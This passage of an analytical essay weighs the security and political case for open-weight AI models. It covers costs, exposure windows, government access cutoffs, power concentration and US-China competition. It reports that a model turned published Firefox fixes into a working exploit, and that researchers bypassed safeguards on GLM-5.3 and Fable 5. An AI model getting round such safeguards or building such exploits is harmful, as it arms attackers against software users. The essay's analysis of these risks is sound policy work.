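| Nemotron 3 Ultra | United States | Yes | 0.56 | $17 |
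| Gemma 4 31B | United States | Yes | 0.52 | $0.70 |

The differences among the top models are too small to rank them. GLM-5.3-flash scored only 0.70 in another run, and Garg and colleagues claim only that the best open models match the best closed ones. The difference in cost is much clearer, and it matters to a hospital or small company that wants to check its logs every day. Some companies also publish models built for defence. One example, mentioned by The Next Web, is Cisco's Antares, a group of open-weight models that search code for flaws.

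### Whether attackers gain more

A model that reads attack logs well can usually help with attacks too, so defenders' gains don't settle the matter. Much depends on how quickly fixes reach users:

Exposure = time until users install a fix − time an attacker needs to exploit the flaw

Attackers can start work as soon as a software project publishes corrected code, because anyone can compare it with the old version and see what was wrong. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious website. The experiments compromised six recent Firefox releases.

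If users install a fix after 14 days and a skilled attacker needs 10 days to exploit the flaw, users are exposed for 4 days. If a model cuts the attacker's time to 1 day, they are exposed for 13 days. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws sooner, but users won't install fixes any faster, and each extra fix defenders publish gives attackers another to study. Defenders gain more than attackers only if they can also distribute fixes faster.

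Restricted access gives defenders a head start that open release can't. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's selected partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software while few others had a comparable model. The researchers also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but they accept that the model can also help defenders.

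Real-world events haven't settled the question. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Anthropic's Mythos had leaked in April, because little visible harm had followed the release of GLM-5.3. After a wave of critical software flaws came to light in October, he largely stood by the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) but admitted he was nervous about it. Flaws that people disclose and fix partly reflect defenders' work, so the wave is poor evidence for either side.

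Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, wants policy to concentrate on helping defenders adopt AI quickly, even if attackers sometimes get access to closed models too. That seems right for the models already in circulation, but it is a weaker reason to publish the next one. Large companies can often get closed models through trusted-access programmes, so a new open release mainly helps attackers and the defenders those programmes leave out. Hugging Face managed with a model well behind the best closed ones.

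### Users nobody can cut off

Customers of a closed model can lose access to it overnight. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

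A government order restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the order didn't cover. The government let some American organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the end of the restrictions.

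The interruption probably did limited damage, since few customers could have come to depend on a three-day-old model and Anthropic's other models kept working. But it showed that a government can take a hosted model away from foreign users within hours. Someone who runs K3 on their own servers doesn't face this risk, and the developer can't change or retire their copy. Most K3 users go through a host, however, and a government can give orders to hosts too. These users are better protected than Anthropic's customers only if they can switch to a host in another country.

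Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, makes the most serious objection to the independence argument. Countries can keep a weight file forever, but they depend on whoever supplies the next one. A rough calculation shows how quickly this would matter. On Mozilla's estimates of a 4.4-month lag and a 5.5-month doubling time, a year without new open models would raise the ratio between the task lengths that closed and open models can handle from about 1.7 to

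2^((4.4 + 12) / 5.5) ≈ 7.9

Users also depend on the hardware that runs the model. In 2025 Malaysia launched what it called sovereign AI, a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips, and withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sharma compares this with telecoms, where China lent countries such as Ethiopia money to buy Chinese networks that later proved hard to replace. DeepSeek has designed a data format for future Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the day of its release this spring.

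Sharma admits that the dependence is still shallow. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and developers in Southeast Asia deliberately build on both countries' models. For now, holding the weights gives a user time to find a new supplier. That is much less than self-sufficiency, but a bank is far better off with a year to replace a model than with an evening.

### Who controls advanced AI

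A supplier that can cut people off also has power over them. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The argument assumes that control of the most capable AI brings great economic and political power, and that publishing weights spreads that power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that keeping some models closed could concentrate much power, but that publishing others could enable acute misuse.

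*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) explains why open weights matter to political activists. The Human Rights Foundation, which Gladstein works with, has trained dissidents to use AI for tasks such as organising protests and building apps for prisoners' families. The company running a closed service can read their requests and may have to hand them to a government, and it usually requires a bank card that many people can't get. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak for the AI assistants activists need, so the best protection is still limited to people with better equipment.

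Publishing weights does less to spread power among companies and states, because power also comes from chips. A company with a thousand times as many chips as its rival can run about a thousand times as many copies of the same model. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the world's computing capacity, and open weights don't change that. The largest open models also come from a few Chinese companies that increasingly need Beijing's permission to publish. Open weights limit power mainly by stopping a model's owner from excluding people or charging them whatever it likes.

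The privacy that protects Gladstein's dissident also protects a ransomware gang. Whether wider access makes people safer depends on how much harm one holder can do alone. If each holder of a dangerous ability had a 0.1% chance of abusing it, the chance of at least one abuse would be 0.5% with five holders and over 99% with 5,000. One abuse of an ability like engineering a pathogen could be catastrophic, which is a reason to keep it among very few people. For writing, planning or ordinary programming, one abuser does limited damage, and dependence on a handful of suppliers may be the greater danger. But the same model often has both kinds of ability. The safety standards that Özcan and colleagues propose could help separate such models, though whoever applied them would also hold a good deal of power.

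### Whether American models would displace Chinese ones

Some American supporters of open release argue that the world would be less safe if American developers stopped publishing open-weight models. Hedlin reasons that companies and governments will use such models regardless of US policy, because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Without new American releases, users would turn to Chinese models with weaker safeguards. Hedlin adds that American developers could make the whole supply safer by publishing more models with better safeguards. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* likewise predicts that shutting down American releases would redirect the spread of open AI towards China without slowing Chinese progress.

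The prediction about withdrawal is plausible. American models had about 35% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted for China, the United States and Europe up to March 2026, and for most people who gave up those models, the closest substitutes would be Chinese models. The effect on heavier use would be smaller, because Chinese developers already dominate open-weight traffic on OpenRouter.

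There is less evidence that American releases would win those users back. Customers switch quickly, as they did from Llama, so they could switch back to an American model. But it would have to be better, and recent American ones mostly haven't been. Garg and colleagues found that ten of the eleven Chinese open models they tested scored higher than Inkling, the best American one. They didn't test Meta's Muse Spark Open, which may do better. Hedlin thinks closing the gap would take tens of billions of dollars in government purchase commitments.

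Even if all ordinary users switched away from Chinese models, attackers could still use them. Someone planning a crime can choose the least protected model available, however unpopular, and GLM-5.3 will stay available. Displacing Chinese models could still help in other ways, because businesses would run models that behave more safely by default, and Chinese developers that charge hosts would have less money for new releases.

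American safeguards would also have to keep working after a model's weights are published, and no known method achieves this well for safeguards against hacking. An American model good enough to draw programmers away from GLM or Kimi would probably also be better at exploiting software, and attackers could download it. So a release meant to displace less safe models could leave attackers better equipped.

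Hedlin makes two arguments that don't depend on displacement. The first is that American researchers could share methods for building safer open models with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. They could do much of this by publishing papers and small test models, without releasing the most capable weights. The second is that China would take a proposal for joint limits on open models more seriously if the limits also applied to American models. Otherwise Beijing could dismiss the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry.
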